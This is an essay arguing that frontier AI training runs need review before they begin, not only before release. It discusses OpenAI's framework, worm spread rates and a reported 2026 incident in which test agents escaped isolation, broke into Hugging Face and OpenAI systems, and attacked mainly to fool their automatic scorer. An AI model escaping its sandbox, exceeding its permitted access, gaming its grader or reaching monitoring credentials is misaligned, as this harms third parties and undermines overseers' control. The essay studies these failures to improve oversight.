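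Drug monitoring depends on repeated cases of harm. A group that makes a biological weapon with a model's help may use it only once, and hospitals have no victims to report before then. A developer that hosts the model can search its logs for attempts, but the questions asked early in an attempt may look much like a student's questions about microbiology.

Years without an attack are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack is the same every year, three years without one are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with an annual chance as high as 63%. Even thirty such years would lower the upper limit only to about 10%. Hardly anybody thinks the true chance is near 63%, but they need reasons other than the absence of attacks.

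OpenAI, the company most closely associated with learning from use, accepts that monitoring may come too late to prevent the gravest harms. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework only if it expects the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. In a footnote, the company calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

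OpenAI's framework sets two levels of capability in biology. A model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps someone with basic training to make a known threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the laboratory work itself through connected equipment. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, and has to halt development until it has specified them.

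### Attacks that spread faster than people respond

In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer spread so quickly that the number of infected machines at first doubled roughly every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier that would have protected anyone who installed it, but on the day, the worm spread faster than people could respond.

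In the formula for deciding when a gate is worthwhile, a faulty product does the same harm every day, but an attack that spreads from machine to machine doesn't do harm at a constant rate. If it starts with one computer and doubles every ten minutes, it reaches 64 computers after an hour and 4,096 after two. Stopping it after one hour instead of two prevents 98% of the harm, whereas it would prevent half if harm accrued at a constant rate. But cutting the response time from two days to one would achieve almost nothing, because the attack would already have reached every machine it could.

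Monitoring therefore has to work as fast as the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system. Automatic detectors examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

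A one-hour target is impressive, but an hour is still long enough for the hypothetical attack to reach 64 computers. The hour also starts only when the system detects something. Pausing the model doesn't remove any program it has already left on someone else's computer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security holes. The models ran as agents, which take actions on their own, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The research model carried out most of the break-in. Because the tests were internal, neither model had the kind of safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products.

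Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes findings by OpenAI and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The two groups concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026).

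The dates below come from Forlini and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
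| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The detection delay was 12 days if counted from 8 July, and the victim disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, but it did not know during those 12 days that it needed to.

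On 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and, according to Axios, could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. An intruder that can interfere with monitoring is especially dangerous to a company that relies on it. OpenAI could probably have prevented the break-in if it had recognised its part in the earlier attack when Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI explains that it had focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it thought were the riskiest activities. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

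After the attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A separate finding about its next model, Astra, had contributed to the slowdown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

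A review just before public release comes too late to prevent harm like this, and even a review at the start of testing would not have been enough. In September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models, after an agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that this agent was working on a training task. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July got round restrictions while employees were using it for ordinary work.

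### Reviewing a training run

A model that can attack other companies' computers becomes dangerous when the developer first lets it run code or use tools, usually during training, so the review has to come before then. Because there is no finished model to test at the start of training, the reviewer has to examine other things, such as whether the training environment is isolated, what the monitoring covers and who can stop the run. The reviewer can also test earlier versions of the model and repeat the tests as training continues.

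A safety case is one way to organise such a review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Builders of nuclear plants and aircraft already use safety cases. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, and support this with the results of attempts to break out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

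The safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September 2026, before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues, would ideally amount to a full safety case, which the company called "an aspirational north star". Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, the running of the training, and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommendations:

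- avoid rewarding models for cheating in training
- track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits that block further progress
- let the strongest models available attack the training environment, to find its gaps first
- pause a run automatically when the monitoring raises a high-priority alarm
- keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter

These guidelines address much of what went wrong in July. An automatic pause, for instance, would remove the half hour that staff have to check an alert, and under the guidelines on-call staff could not have let the test continue on 27 June. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI covers internal and external deployment with separate safety reviews. It also required Astra to pass an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend, before more employees could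 use it. By November OpenAI thought the responsible course was to train frontier models without any live internet access.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the safety-case guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI judges its own case. Under the 2025 framework an internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. A committee of the board oversees their decisions, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

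Independent reviewers would need much better access than they usually get. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which reveals little about risks inside the company. They want evaluators to work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's, and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. In a promising first trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

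Better monitoring during the July test could have limited the attack or stopped it early, so none of this is an argument against monitoring. But someone would have had to check before the test began that the monitoring was working.

### Near misses and weaker models

One reply is that disasters usually come with warnings. Before a model does something catastrophic, a weaker model will probably try it and fail, or do it on a small scale, and the developer can learn from the attempt.

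The Hugging Face case gives this reply some support. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet about six weeks before the main attack, and a security tool had raised an alert 11 days before it. The break-in itself served as a further warning, and OpenAI responded with pauses, wider monitoring and the call for safety cases. The break-in did fairly little harm compared with what a similar attack on a hospital might have done.

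But warnings help only if people act on them. Suppose near misses and disasters come in random order, with an average of 20 near misses for every disaster. If the developer fixes the problem after the first near miss, the chance of a disaster before it acts is 1 in 21, or about 5%. If staff recognise and act on only one near miss in ten, that chance rises to 1 in 3. In May and June, OpenAI's staff let the testing continue after both warnings. On 20 July, the day it discovered its part in the attack, OpenAI published the post that drew a favourable lesson about iterative deployment from the long-running model.

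OpenAI also had warning from weaker models. It first treated a model as High risk for cybersecurity in February 2026, which gave it six months' useful notice before August, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company had promised in April 2025 to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but in August 2026 it was still working out its stronger security requirements.

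Developers can't count on hearing about near misses in biology, because a group that fails to grow a pathogen in a rented laboratory has every reason to keep quiet. Warnings have to come mostly from tests, such as the one Zhang cites, in which the best models came close to human experts on practical laboratory knowledge. Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it, so developers can't tell from this result how close a novice is to making a weapon. Still, such tests can provide a warning without loss of life if developers act on the results before release, which is an argument for pre-release review.

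### Deaths from waiting are irreversible too

Another reply is that a death from waiting for a medicine is as irreversible as a death from taking it. This is correct, so irreversibility alone cannot justify review. The size and likelihood of each loss also matter.

If a hypothetical model would save 1,000 lives a year by helping doctors diagnose illness, a two-week pause in its training that delayed its release by as long would lead to about 38 deaths the model could have prevented. If the danger is an event that would kill 10,000 people, the pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that event by at least about 0.4 percentage points. Pausing without improving anything doesn't lower that chance, so a developer should be able to name the repairs it intends to make.

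The reply is weaker when the benefits are uncertain. Women who didn't get DES missed no benefit, because the drug didn't prevent miscarriages. The reply is also weaker when doctors can keep using the previous model during the pause.

The reply is stronger in cybersecurity. Developers can give defenders early access to a finished model while restricting it for others, but during a pause in training defenders have to wait too. If a rival's dangerous model were only weeks away, a long pause could leave defenders worse off.

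### Catastrophes with no stated probability

The last reply is that anybody can imagine a catastrophe. Developers are right to object that no product could pass review if a critic had only to say that it might kill millions, without saying how likely that is.

The criteria in OpenAI's framework offer a partial remedy. Besides being grave and either immediate or irremediable, a tracked risk must have an identifiable path from the model to the harm. It must also be measurable by tests and go beyond what people could already do without frontier AI. A vague fear that chatbots will bring down civilisation would not meet these criteria, because it specifies neither a path nor a test.

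The case for review before release has been much stronger for cyberattacks since July 2026, when agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. That incident demonstrated part of the path to severe harm. It killed no one and caused far less damage than the framework's definition of severe harm requires, so it is evidence of what agents can do, but not of how many people an attack would kill. For biological weapons, the path is plausible and tests measure part of it, but there has been no comparable incident. Review before release is still justified for that capability, though the right threshold is less certain.

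Criteria like these don't give a probability, and even written thresholds can be disputed. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several experts who thought the models behind the break-in had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded the wording was vague. It refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had used would qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about this. By mid-August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

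A later proposal, made by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on 1 December 2026, has a similar problem. It would require developers to show adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability, defined partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. For the first level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If that continues, developers will have to rely less on monitoring as their models become more dangerous.

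A developer that demands a probability from its critics should have to give one for its own claim that a training run is safe. OpenAI did not expect its July test to end in a break-in. Nobody could have calculated the exact risk beforehand, but a reviewer could have asked which runs were monitored and learned that some were not.
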